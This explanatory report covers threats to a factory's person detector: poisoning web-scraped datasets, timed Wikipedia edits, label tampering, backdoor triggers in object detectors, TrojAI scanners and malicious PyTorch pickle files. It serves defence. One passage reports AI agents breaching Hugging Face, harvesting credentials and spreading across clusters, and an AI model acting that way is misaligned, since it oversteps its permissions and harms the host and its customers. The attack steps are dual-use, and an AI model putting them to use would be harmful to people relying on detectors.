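Nobody appears to have repeated the count of buyable domains since 2023. The closest newer figure comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), which reports that a crawl of DataComp links retrieved 76.1% of the images, about 283 million. The failure rate is a poor measure of how many domains an attacker could buy, because a dead link may be on a domain that someone still owns.

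After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their 2023 research, six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that lets a downloader detect a changed file. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download them never checked the hashes. Three large web datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. CommonPool's list includes an image hash in each row, according to Hong and colleagues.

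The biggest change to a link dataset came in December 2023, when LAION withdrew LAION-5B after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION-5B combines the three 2022 LAION collections in the table. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024. It leaves out 2,236 links and keeps about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Removing links to known illegal images does not address the risk from domains that lapse later.

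*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from four countries, warns users not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in its summary that the guidance names both split-view poisoning and the timed edits described below. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also warns that datasets from public websites can increase supply-chain risks.

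### Edits timed for a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues call their other attack frontrunning poisoning. It works on sites that anybody can edit, and they studied it on Wikipedia. AI developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopaedia that its operator, Wikimedia, publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a training set. But if the copying reaches an article while a false edit is in place, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

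When they did the research, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order, and the job took nearly a day. The pace hardly varied between snapshots and Wikimedia published the start time, so an attacker could estimate when an article's turn would come:

*expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)*

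If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, a new one that starts at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:20. Such predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. The time of the previous copy was uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average, so an attacker could expect to predict the time of the next copy to within an hour.

A malicious Wikipedia edit fails if it is made after the article is copied into the snapshot, or if somebody reverts it before then. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Carlini and colleagues looked for the edit time that best balanced these two risks. Counting doubtful timings as failures, they estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

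The researchers made no edits and calculated all of this from Wikipedia's edit history. They expect bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these rates. They told Wikimedia about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until trusted editors had corrected it.

The estimates concern text articles, so they are more relevant to language models than to a factory camera. A volunteer-edited photo collection could have the same weakness if its snapshots were taken on a predictable schedule.

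### Storage, libraries and labels

Once the factory's photographs are on a disk in the training network, an insider with write access can change them. The insider could be a disgruntled colleague or an intruder who has taken over an office computer. Moving a bounding box takes only a small edit to a text file. A reputable source and an encrypted download don't prevent this, because the data is altered after it arrives. In its guidance, the NSA asks organisations to secure data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

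A malicious preprocessing library can alter the data without separate access to the disk, because the engineer runs it on the data. Whoever controls the library's releases can publish a version that damages images while resizing them. A local attacker can cause the same damage by changing the installed copy.

The photograph from the first section is 1,280 pixels wide, with the worker between pixels 320 and 480. If the library cut 320 pixels off the left side but left the label unchanged, the worker would be between pixels 0 and 160. The label would still centre the box at 0.3125 of the image's width and make it 0.125 wide. In the cropped image, which is 960 pixels wide, the box would run from pixel 240 to pixel 360 and contain no part of the worker.

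Balayn and colleagues warn of a similar accident, in which cropping an image after labelling removes the thing the label describes. So little of this processing is recorded that an outsider would struggle to tell a malicious crop from a careless one. The NSA recommends storing every permanently resized, cropped or flipped image as a new entry, with a record of the change.

Dataset creators may also pay another company to draw the boxes. An annotator there can mislabel images through their work account, and an outsider can do the same with a stolen account. The altered labels then reach the training network in a delivery the team is expecting. If the factory used such a supplier, its threat model would need another trust zone and another connection.

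The Australian policy paper *Poison the Well* (Falk and Brown, 2023) treats human labelling as one of two key threats to AI training data, though it is about language models. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) includes annotation pipelines among the places that states, criminals, competitors and insiders could plausibly poison. There seems to be no confirmed case of a supplier sabotaging a vision dataset, and sabotage would be hard to distinguish from sloppy work.

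### Has anybody done it?

There seems to be no documented case of an attacker altering a public vision dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked for one by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They compared images by appearance for CC-3M domains with more than ten images and found only one such domain. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement.

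The researchers found no match in LAION-400M. About 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly, but the researchers inspected only a sample of a few thousand domains, none of which looked malicious. An attacker who replaced a handful of images with similar ones could easily have gone undetected.

INSS (2026) lists prominent real-world poisoning cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the Pravda network's poisoning of AI systems and Wikipedia, and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. Only one entry involves a vision dataset, the 2023 work on LAION and Wikipedia, and that work altered no public data.

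An attacker came closest to altering training data in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's list of links. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the site's dataset-processing software and run code on one of its machines. The attacker, an autonomous system of AI agents, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

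According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype were involved in the incident. Dubach also reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, and that the agents reached five customer datasets.

An intruder with working credentials inside a dataset host may well be able to change the files it serves. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, but a team that downloaded a dataset during the intrusion, and has no independent record of what it should contain, depends on that investigation to know that the files weren't altered.

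## What does altered training data do to a detector?

Altered training data can make the factory's detector worse on every photograph or plant a backdoor activated by a trigger, such as a patterned sticker.

If altered training data makes a detector worse overall, the team has a fair chance of noticing, because the detector will score badly on its test images. The chance is smaller if the test images came from the same tampered download. A backdoored detector passes the same test because none of the test images contains the trigger.

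### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe the size of a poisoning attack by its poisoning rate:

*poisoning rate = altered training images / all training images*

If the factory has 10,000 photographs and an attacker alters 2,000 of them, the rate is 20%. Some researchers count altered objects or labels instead of images, so rates from different papers aren't always comparable.

The attack success rate measures what happens once the trigger appears. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, the work that introduced backdoor attacks on object detectors, define it separately for each goal. For an attack that hides people, it is:

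*attack success rate = people who vanish when the trigger is present / all labelled people in the test images*

A person counts as vanished if the trigger lowers the confidence of their box from above 0.5 to below it. Suppose the test images contain 200 people, and the detector finds 180 of them without the trigger and 60 with it. Then 120 people have vanished, and the attack's success rate is 120 / 200, or 60%. For invented objects, the rate is the number of false boxes on triggers divided by the number of triggers. For changed classes, it is the number of objects that take on the attacker's class divided by the number of objects from other classes.

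### Changes to the photograph and the label

An image classifier assigns one label to each picture, so an attacker can only make that label wrong. A detector also predicts how many objects there are and where they are, which gives an attacker more possible goals. The table shows these goals for the factory photograph from the first section, in which the worker's label is `0 0.3125 0.5 0.125 0.5`. Class 0 is "person" and class 1 is "forklift".

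| Goal | Change to the photograph | Change to the label file |
|---|---|---|
| Make the worker vanish | Add the trigger on the worker | Delete the row |
| Invent a worker | Add the trigger on an empty patch of floor | Add a row for a box around the trigger: `0 0.625 0.5 0.0234 0.0833` |
| Change the worker's class | Add the trigger on the worker | Change the first number: `1 0.3125 0.5 0.125 0.5` |
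| Shift the worker's box | None, or add the trigger | Change the position: `0 0.4375 0.5 0.125 0.5` |

During training, the software corrects the detector whenever its boxes don't match the labels. If no worker with the sticker is labelled, a box around such a worker counts as an error, and the detector learns not to draw one. Workers without the sticker keep their labels, so the detector still learns to find them.

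The invented worker in the table measures 30 by 60 pixels, the size Chan and colleagues used for their false boxes. They also tested a version of the class change in which one trigger in the corner of the picture changes the class of every object in it.

None of their attacks shifts a box. The shifted box in the table lies 160 pixels too far to the right and doesn't overlap the worker. If the control program stops the press only when someone is inside a marked danger area, a detector trained on such labels could report that a worker is outside the area when they are inside it.

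### Moved labels in a pedestrian detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, measured how much damage misplaced labels do. They used CityPersons, a set of street photographs from 27 German cities, with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. Their attack moved the centre of each pedestrian's label, with a probability of 10%, to another detailed spot in the picture, such as a tree or a streetlight. The attack uses no trigger, so it degrades the detector without planting a backdoor.

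The 10% applies to each label, not to each image. In a scene with five pedestrians, the chance that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the share of affected images may have been well above 10%.

The researchers scored the detector by its log-average miss rate, for which lower is better. The miss rate is 1 minus the recall, so it falls when an engineer lowers the confidence threshold, at the price of more false boxes. The metric therefore sets nine limits on false boxes, from 0.01 to 1 per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and takes the miss rate at each. With 500 images, the strictest limit allows 5 false boxes in the whole set and the loosest allows 500. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates *m₁* to *m₉*:

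*log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]*

A detector that has learned to put boxes on streetlights reaches each limit on false positives sooner. The engineer then has to raise the confidence threshold, which makes the detector miss real pedestrians.

| Pedestrians counted | Clean data | Clean data, with defences | Poisoned data | Poisoned data, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
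| At least 50 pixels tall and 65% visible | 9.9 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| 50 to 75 pixels tall and at least 65% visible | 11.3 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 18.4 |
| At least 50 pixels tall but only 25% to 65% visible | 39.8 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| All at least 20 pixels tall and 20% visible | 35.8 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 |

The four defences were all training techniques. CutMix pastes patches of one photograph, with their labels, into another. Early stopping ends training once the validation score stops improving. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the data, and distillation transfers what the trained model has learned to a smaller one.

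For the clearly visible pedestrians in the first row, the attack more than doubled the miss rate, from 9.9% to 21.7%. The defences brought it down to 12.8% but raised the miss rate on clean data by 1.5 points. They helped less in the last row, where they reversed only 2.5 points of the attack's 8.3-point increase and added the same 2.5 points on clean data.

The harm these defences do to the detector also depends on how strongly a team applies them. In a separate test of training time, the undefended detector settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the data. With the strongest adversarial training, it settled at 23.65% after 450 passes, a higher miss rate than the undefended detector had under attack in the main experiment.

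Zhang and colleagues tested one detector on one dataset, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to others. They also tuned the defences against attacks they already knew, which the factory team wouldn't be able to do. SecMLOps is a framework of staff roles, access controls and data checks, but the experiment measures only the four training techniques.

### The first backdoored detectors

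Chan and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but has no access to the victim's training. They added a small chessboard pattern to images from the public datasets COCO and Pascal VOC, then trained two detectors on them, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, an older model that proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The attacks made the detectors report people who were not there, label other objects as people, or miss people.

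| Goal | Poisoning rate | Success, Faster R-CNN on COCO | Success, YOLOv3 on COCO | Success, YOLOv3 after further training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Turn a nearby object into a person | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Turn every object into a person | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Make a person vanish | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

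The easiest goal is to make the detector report a person who isn't there, because it only has to memorise the pattern. To miss a person who is there, it has to learn that the pattern outweighs everything else that looks like a person. Chan and colleagues checked that the pattern wasn't just covering people up by testing it on clean detectors, where fewer than 5% of people disappeared from the detections.

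The poisoned YOLOv3 models still had an mAP50 of 52.4% to 54.1% on clean COCO images. Poisoning reduced performance by less than 10% in every experiment, so a team without a clean model to compare against would probably not suspect anything.

The last column of the table is closest to the factory's situation, because the researchers trained the poisoned YOLOv3 further on clean images from Pascal VOC, much as the factory team trains a downloaded model on other photographs. After this training, the class-changing attacks mostly stopped working. The attacks that add false detections of people or remove real ones largely still worked, and removal is the dangerous one for a press.

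The trigger can be hard to see. Each altered pixel is a mixture:

*altered pixel = α × trigger pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel*

Chan and colleagues mostly used an α of 0.5. At 0.1, the pattern was almost invisible, and the attacks that create false detections or change classes worked about as well as at 0.5.

A vanishing attack needs many examples of the class it hides. When the researchers targeted sheep, which are much rarer in the data than people, the poisoning rate was only 1% and the success rate was 37.2%. An attacker who wanted to hide a rare type of vehicle would face the same difficulty.

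### Success rates that overstate the harm

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the class-changing attack and found that the detectors often put two boxes on the same object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack, even though the factory's press would still stop if the detector labelled a worker both "forklift" and "person". On COCO, the attack's success rate exceeded 99% on each of three detectors, but the detectors still found the true class for 45% to 76% of the attacked objects.

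Earlier work on vanishing attacks had a similar problem, because researchers often measured success by the fall in mAP, which duplicate and misplaced boxes also lower. Dunnett and colleagues counted vanished objects instead. An earlier attack that shrinks the labels of triggered objects to zero width and height hid 29% of objects from the detector FCOS, 44% from Faster R-CNN and 98% from DINO, a newer detector built on transformers (networks that relate every part of the image to every other part).

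The BadDet+ attack changes the training procedure as well as the training data. It adds a penalty whenever the detector confidently gives the true class to an object with the trigger, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence rises. With half the images poisoned, the attack hid 97% to 98% of objects from FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO. On clean images, FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost about one point of mAP, but DINO fell from 50.4 to 44.4, which a careful team might notice.

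Dunnett and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that vanishing attacks are consistently unreliable unless the attacker can influence the training process, given their own results for DINO. They found that the original class-changing attack outperformed BadDet+ on YOLOv5. With triggers pasted onto traffic signs in fixed positions, the original attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, and the detector still reported the true class for only 3.1% of the signs. Altering images and labels may therefore be enough to attack a team that uses a YOLO model.

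### Attacks with correct labels

All the attacks so far leave visible evidence in the labels. For instance, anybody who opens one of the altered photographs can see a worker without a bounding box. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls these attacks dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, the labels still look right to a human reviewer.

*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) brought clean-label attacks to object detection. The attacker alters only some of the images, leaves the annotation files unchanged and needs no knowledge of the training process. To make the detector miss objects, the attacker places triggers in unlabelled background areas of the training images. The detector learns to associate the trigger with background and later fails to detect a person wearing it.

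Clean-label attacks work less well than attacks that change the labels. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on COCO, the clean-label attack hid between 32% and 38% of objects, depending on the detector. When they varied the size of the triggers during training, it hid between 55% and 80%. The 80% result came from DINO, whose mAP on clean images fell from 50.4 to 38.5, which made the attack much easier to notice. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks on image classifiers also need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often.

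### Triggers in front of a camera

Most of these experiments add the trigger to the test images digitally. *CIS-BA* (2025) points out that this requires image editing, which makes such triggers less of a threat in the real world. An attacker who could edit the factory's video frames could erase the worker from them and wouldn't need a backdoor.

A real sticker used as a trigger looks larger as its wearer walks towards the camera, and it appears at different angles and in different parts of the picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for DETR, an early transformer-based detector. They trained it with a trigger 50 pixels wide in the top left corner of the image. The attack worked 87% of the time when the trigger kept that size and position, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank it to 10 pixels. In a related test, triggers placed only in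 that corner during training worked about 4% of the time on average over 144 positions across the image.

To solve this problem, they photographed a mug from many sides and pasted it into the training images at varying sizes and positions. They report a success rate 36.62% better than that of earlier attacks when the trigger stays in one place, and 70.81% better when averaged over many positions. The mug represents any everyday object, and on a workbench it would look far less suspicious than a chessboard pattern.

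Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on traffic-sign images with a blue square added by computer, then tested them on photographs of signs with a physical trigger attached. The table compares their attack with a simpler one that adds the square and deletes the sign's label. Each figure is the share of signs that disappeared from the detector's output, averaged over several fixed trigger positions.

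| Detector | Deleted labels, digital trigger | Deleted labels, physical trigger | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

Every attack was less effective in the physical world than in digital tests, though even the simpler one hid about a third of the signs from YOLOv5. The class-changing attack from 2022 did better, succeeding 82.1% of the time with physical triggers. These figures are only a rough guide to how the attacks would perform in a factory, because a worker moves and bends in ways that a traffic sign doesn't. Dunnett and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a particular T-shirt hid its wearer from the detector, a more natural trigger for a workplace.

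### How much control these attacks assume

Several of the highest success rates depend on powers that the access routes in the previous section don't provide.

| Work | What the attacker alters | Share altered | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Labels | 10% of labels | An intruder at the dataset host or on the team's disk, or a labelling supplier |
| Chan and colleagues | Images and labels | 10% to 30% of images in most tests | An intruder at the host or on the disk, or somebody who intercepts the download |
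| Dunnett and colleagues | Images, labels and the training procedure | 50% of images | A malicious contributor to the training code, or whoever trains the model for the victim |
| Liu and colleagues | Everything, including the finished model | 30% or 70% of images | A malicious model provider |

An attacker who buys expired domains falls far short of these rates. COCO has about 118,000 training images, so a rate of 20% means altering nearly 24,000 of them. $1,000 worth of domains covered less than 1% of any dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined. Without access to the labels, the buyer can't carry out most dirty-label attacks, and clean-label attacks tend to need more images. None of these experiments shows that a domain buyer could plant a dependable backdoor in a detector, though a buyer could still degrade one slightly.

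A labelling supplier has the opposite limitation, because its staff can change every label but can't paste anything into a photograph. They might instead use something already in the photographs as the trigger. For example, they could leave out the box around every worker who happens to wear a certain jacket, and the jacket would then serve as the trigger. CIS-BA mentions attacks that exploit combinations of objects and labels, but all the success rates above come from triggers that somebody added to the images.

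The two attacks in the lower half of the table represent a different threat, which arises if the factory downloads a pretrained detector. Whoever trained that detector had complete control over the data and the procedure, so the 97% to 98% that Dunnett and colleagues reached on COCO is the more relevant figure in that case.

### Searching the training data

The high poisoning rates make a dirty-label attack easy to find if anybody checks the data. Suppose 20% of the factory's photographs show a worker with no bounding box, and an engineer opens 20 photographs at random. The chance of seeing at least one missing box is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 2%, and the engineer would have to open about 3,000 photographs to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the engineer spots every missing box and treats it as suspicious, although honest labelling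 mistakes look the same.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a more systematic audit, which involves keeping a set of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10% of the training data, and comparing new data with it. Software flags statistical anomalies for people to review. The paper does not say how many poisoned labels such an audit catches.

A label audit can't find a clean-label attack, because every label is correct. A reviewer would have to notice the same odd pattern recurring in the image backgrounds.

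### Searching the finished model

A team that downloads a pretrained detector usually has no training data to inspect. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up its TrojAI programme for this situation. In each round, research teams submitted programs to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and the organisers tested the programs on models the teams hadn't seen.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One is trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from the model to a pattern that would set off the backdoor. The most successful program of this kind for object detectors, ODSCAN, works roughly as follows:

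1. It uses a few clean images to choose pairs of classes that an attack may connect, such as "person" and "forklift".
2. It places a patch near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch's pixels to push the predicted boxes towards the second class.
3. It keeps the boxes that respond most strongly and continues with those, while holding the patch to the shape of a polygon, since real triggers are usually stickers or objects.
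4. It tests the finished patch on the images, and flags the model if the patch changes enough boxes with enough confidence.

The backdoor scanner ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 61% for scanners that its developers had adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older scanners took 50 hours on average.

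Some scanning errors are hard to avoid, because a patch that exploits a weakness in a clean detector can fool it more than half the time, and a reconstructed backdoor trigger sometimes works only 50% to 70% of the time. False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the competition. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 6% of clean models, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every backdoored model.

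The other approach is to look for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier on the weights of models already known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI scored such programs by AUC, the probability that a program rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

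| TrojAI round for object detectors | Weight analysis | Best trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In the second round, the test models and triggers differed from those the teams had practised on, and the weight classifier did little better than chance. Huster and colleagues report that their method generally needs about 50 example models of the same architecture. The factory team has one model and no examples to train on, so trigger reconstruction is the more realistic choice.

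### Watching for the trigger

A third option is to check each incoming picture without changing the model. Detector Cleanse, built by Chan and colleagues, blends pieces of other objects into each predicted box 100 times and tracks how the predicted class changes. An ordinary worker becomes harder to recognise as the pieces vary, but the prediction hardly changes if a trigger is forcing the class. The sign of a vanishing attack is instead an unusually uncertain prediction.

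The test used 500 clean and 500 triggered images for each attack. At the middle of three settings, the check classified 91.0% of images correctly for the attack that invents objects and 87.3% for the attack that makes them vanish. For the vanishing attack, 7.7% were wrongly accepted and 5.0% wrongly rejected. These two figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 1,000 images. If so, the check missed about 15% of the triggered images and raised a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones. On a camera that delivers ten frames a second, that would be one false alarm every second on average.

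### Attacks built to evade the defences

The TrojAI teams also built attacks to test their own methods. Trigger reconstruction repeatedly makes small changes to a patch and keeps those that bring the model closer to the wrong answer. This works because backdoored models tend to respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger. An attack called GRASP trains the model to respond more narrowly, so patterns close to the trigger give the search little guidance. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP defeats reconstruction methods of this kind and remains as effective against other defences. The result concerns image classifiers. ODSCAN's targets did include detector backdoors that respond only to an exact pattern, but the two object-detection rounds took place years before BadDet+ and DETOUR, so scores from those rounds can't be applied to these newer attacks.

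Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Dunnett and colleagues trained their backdoored traffic-sign detectors further on 50 or 100 clean images, using both an ordinary method and one designed to erase backdoors. In most cases the vanishing attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. If the factory team finds a backdoor, it would do better to train a new model on data it has checked than to try to repair the old one.

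## How can a model file harm the system that loads it?

The pretrained .pt file that the factory team downloads could run hidden code on the training computer, or it could load normally but contain a detector that misses people.

An attacker can replace a model file at its host or on the team's own disk. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists typosquatting, which is publishing a model under a name easily mistaken for that of a popular one. *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement by PyTorch's developers, cites an insider attack on large training runs at the technology company ByteDance, where an intern's methods included putting malicious code into model checkpoints.

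### How loading a file can run code

A .pt file is normally a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive stores the weights as raw arrays of numbers, and a separate entry called `data.pkl` contains the instructions for assembling them into a Python object. Rebuilding objects from a file is called deserialisation.

The instructions are in pickle and amount to a small program. An interpreter called the Pickle Machine executes it using a stack, a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top. To rebuild one array of weights, the machine does roughly this:

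1. It reads the name of a function from the file, imports that function and puts it on the stack.
2. It adds the function's arguments, such as the shape of the array.
3. It calls the function with those arguments and leaves the result on the stack.
4. At the end of the program, it returns whatever is on top of the stack.

The name in step 1 is plain text, and the standard Pickle Machine imports whatever function it names. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the commands as its arguments. These commands run with the engineer's permissions before the model processes any images. Trail of Bits identifies the two instructions that make this possible as GLOBAL, which imports a function, and REDUCE, which calls it.

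Legitimate model files also need function calls, because Python can't rebuild every object from stored values alone. A programmer can give a class a special method that returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when saving the object and calls the function when loading the file. Kellas and colleagues collected 51 models for YOLOv11, a recent Ultralytics detector, and found that together they imported 63 different functions and classes and called 11. A defender therefore can't reject every file that calls a function, and has to decide which calls to allow.

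Switching to another file format may not remove the risk. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes the same attack on files saved with JobLib and Dill, two other Python tools for storing objects. Kellas and colleagues report that TorchScript and H5 files can also contain executable content.

### Two routes through YOLOv7

Crighton and colleagues found pickle loading in seven of YOLOv7's source files (finding 2). They highlighted a function that looks for a named model on the disk, downloads it if it is missing and loads it immediately. Whoever controls the download site can run code on the computer of anyone who uses that function. In their example, the file steals the victim's credentials and then loads a working model. At the factory, those credentials might give access to the disk with the training photographs or the folder where the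 exported model is stored before it goes to the plant.

The consultants rated this finding high in severity and difficulty. The attacker first has to get a file to the victim, and someone who can do that may have more direct ways to attack.

Finding 4 has the same ratings but a different mechanism. YOLOv7 needs a list of layers before it can build a network. If the user supplies an architecture file, YOLOv7 uses the list in that file. Otherwise it takes the list from the pretrained model, which carries a copy as an attribute named `yaml`. In both cases, YOLOv7 passes some of the text to a Python function, `eval`, that executes text as code. (The next section deals with architecture files that arrive on their own.)

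Code hidden in the embedded list runs after the file has loaded, when YOLOv7 builds the network. Because the code is ordinary text until then, a defence that only controls which functions pickle may call does not block it. If the factory team passes its own architecture file, YOLOv7 ignores the embedded list, but the team still has to load the pickle.

As a quick fix for finding 4, Crighton and colleagues recommended accepting pretrained weights only from YOLOv7's own repository and checking each download against a known checksum. For the longer term, they recommended a storage format that can't run code. When Trail of Bits published the findings in November 2023, it had not been able to reach the maintainers, and the flaws were unfixed.

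### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch has a restricted loader, which a programmer selects with `weights_only=True`. It replaces the standard pickle interpreter with one that imports nothing during loading and calls only functions on an allow-list. By default, the list covers little more than what is needed to load a state dict, which is a table of weights by name. The program builds the network from its own code and then copies the weights in.

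Kellas and colleagues date the `weights_only` option to PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022. Programmers had to turn it on themselves until November 2024, when development builds began to use it by default. It became the default for all users in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

This change broke existing software, as PyTorch had warned. A file that stores a whole model object, as YOLOv7's pretrained files do, no longer loads by default. According to the error message, turning the restriction off will probably work, but users should do so only if they trust the source. An engineer whose training run has just failed may well turn it off without considering whether to trust the source. PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False` for old files that contain whole models.

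The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Judging by the fix that PyTorch developers discussed, a restricted load could pass a file to the TorchScript loader, where the restrictions didn't apply.

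PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw eleven weeks before the entry appeared on 18 April 2025. But Crighton and colleagues, among others, had recommended `weights_only` in 2023, when every available version of PyTorch was vulnerable. Teams that followed this advice were safer against ordinary malicious files, but they were still more exposed than they had reason to believe.

Another flaw followed in January 2026. A crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory during a restricted load and might then run code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026). OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes the flaw to poor checking of the pickle instructions and of the metadata about stored arrays, and rates its severity 8.8. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it.

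According to PyTorch, the restricted loader narrows the attack surface but may not prevent problems such as crashes and memory corruption. The current manual page for *torch.load* still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

### How current YOLO software loads weights

PyTorch's default loading setting doesn't protect programs that override it. Ultralytics wraps PyTorch's loading function in one that sets `weights_only=False` unless the calling code specifies a value. The stated reason is that the restricted loader rejects full model checkpoints, which most Ultralytics users have.

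Since version 8.4.67, Ultralytics users have been able to turn on safe loading with the environment variable `ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD`. It uses PyTorch's restricted loader with an automatically generated allow-list of known Ultralytics and PyTorch classes. Ultralytics' *New Release* reports that version 8.4.126, from August 2026, made safe loading faster and reliable when several threads load models at once. Ordinary loading is unchanged, and safe loading is still off by default.

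The same notice mentions that safe loading needs PyTorch 2.6 or newer, and that older versions fall back to ordinary loading. A team could therefore set the variable on an old installation and get no protection from it. What happens to a whole-model .pt file with hidden code depends on the combination of software:

| Software on the training computer | What happens to the file |
|---|---|
| YOLOv7 as reviewed in 2023, PyTorch 2.5.1 or older | The code runs |
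| YOLOv7 as reviewed in 2023, PyTorch 2.6 or newer | Loading should fail, as it does for honest files, until the engineer lifts the restriction |
| Ultralytics with default settings | The code runs |
| Ultralytics with safe loading, PyTorch older than 2.6 | The code runs |
| Ultralytics with safe loading, PyTorch 2.6 to 2.9 | The loader blocks functions that aren't on the allow-list, but the 2026 memory flaw is present |
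| Ultralytics with safe loading, PyTorch 2.10 or newer | The loader blocks functions that aren't on the allow-list |

An allow-list would not necessarily stop the attack in finding 4. If an engineer adds YOLOv7's model class to the list so that the pretrained file loads, the embedded layer list loads with it, and YOLOv7 will evaluate its text as before. That flaw has to be fixed in YOLOv7's own code.

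PyTorch also reads environment variables that affect loading. One forces every call to use the restricted loader, even calls that ask for the unrestricted one, so the factory could use it to overrule a library's choice. Another turns the restriction off wherever a program hasn't set it explicitly. The YOLOv7 threat model includes a local attacker who changes the environment variables PyTorch reads. Such an attacker could now use the second variable to turn off the restriction in those programs, which was not possible in 2023.

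PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training code, has made the same choice as Ultralytics. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists five deserialisation flaws in it. In one, the library passed checkpoints to PyTorch's loader without checking where they came from or whether anyone had altered them. An engineer who never calls the loading function directly may not know which mode it uses.

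### Safetensors

Hugging Face built the safetensors format to store weights without executable code. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, data type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file contains the arrays' values. The loader reads the header and copies the arrays into memory, without looking up any functions by name.

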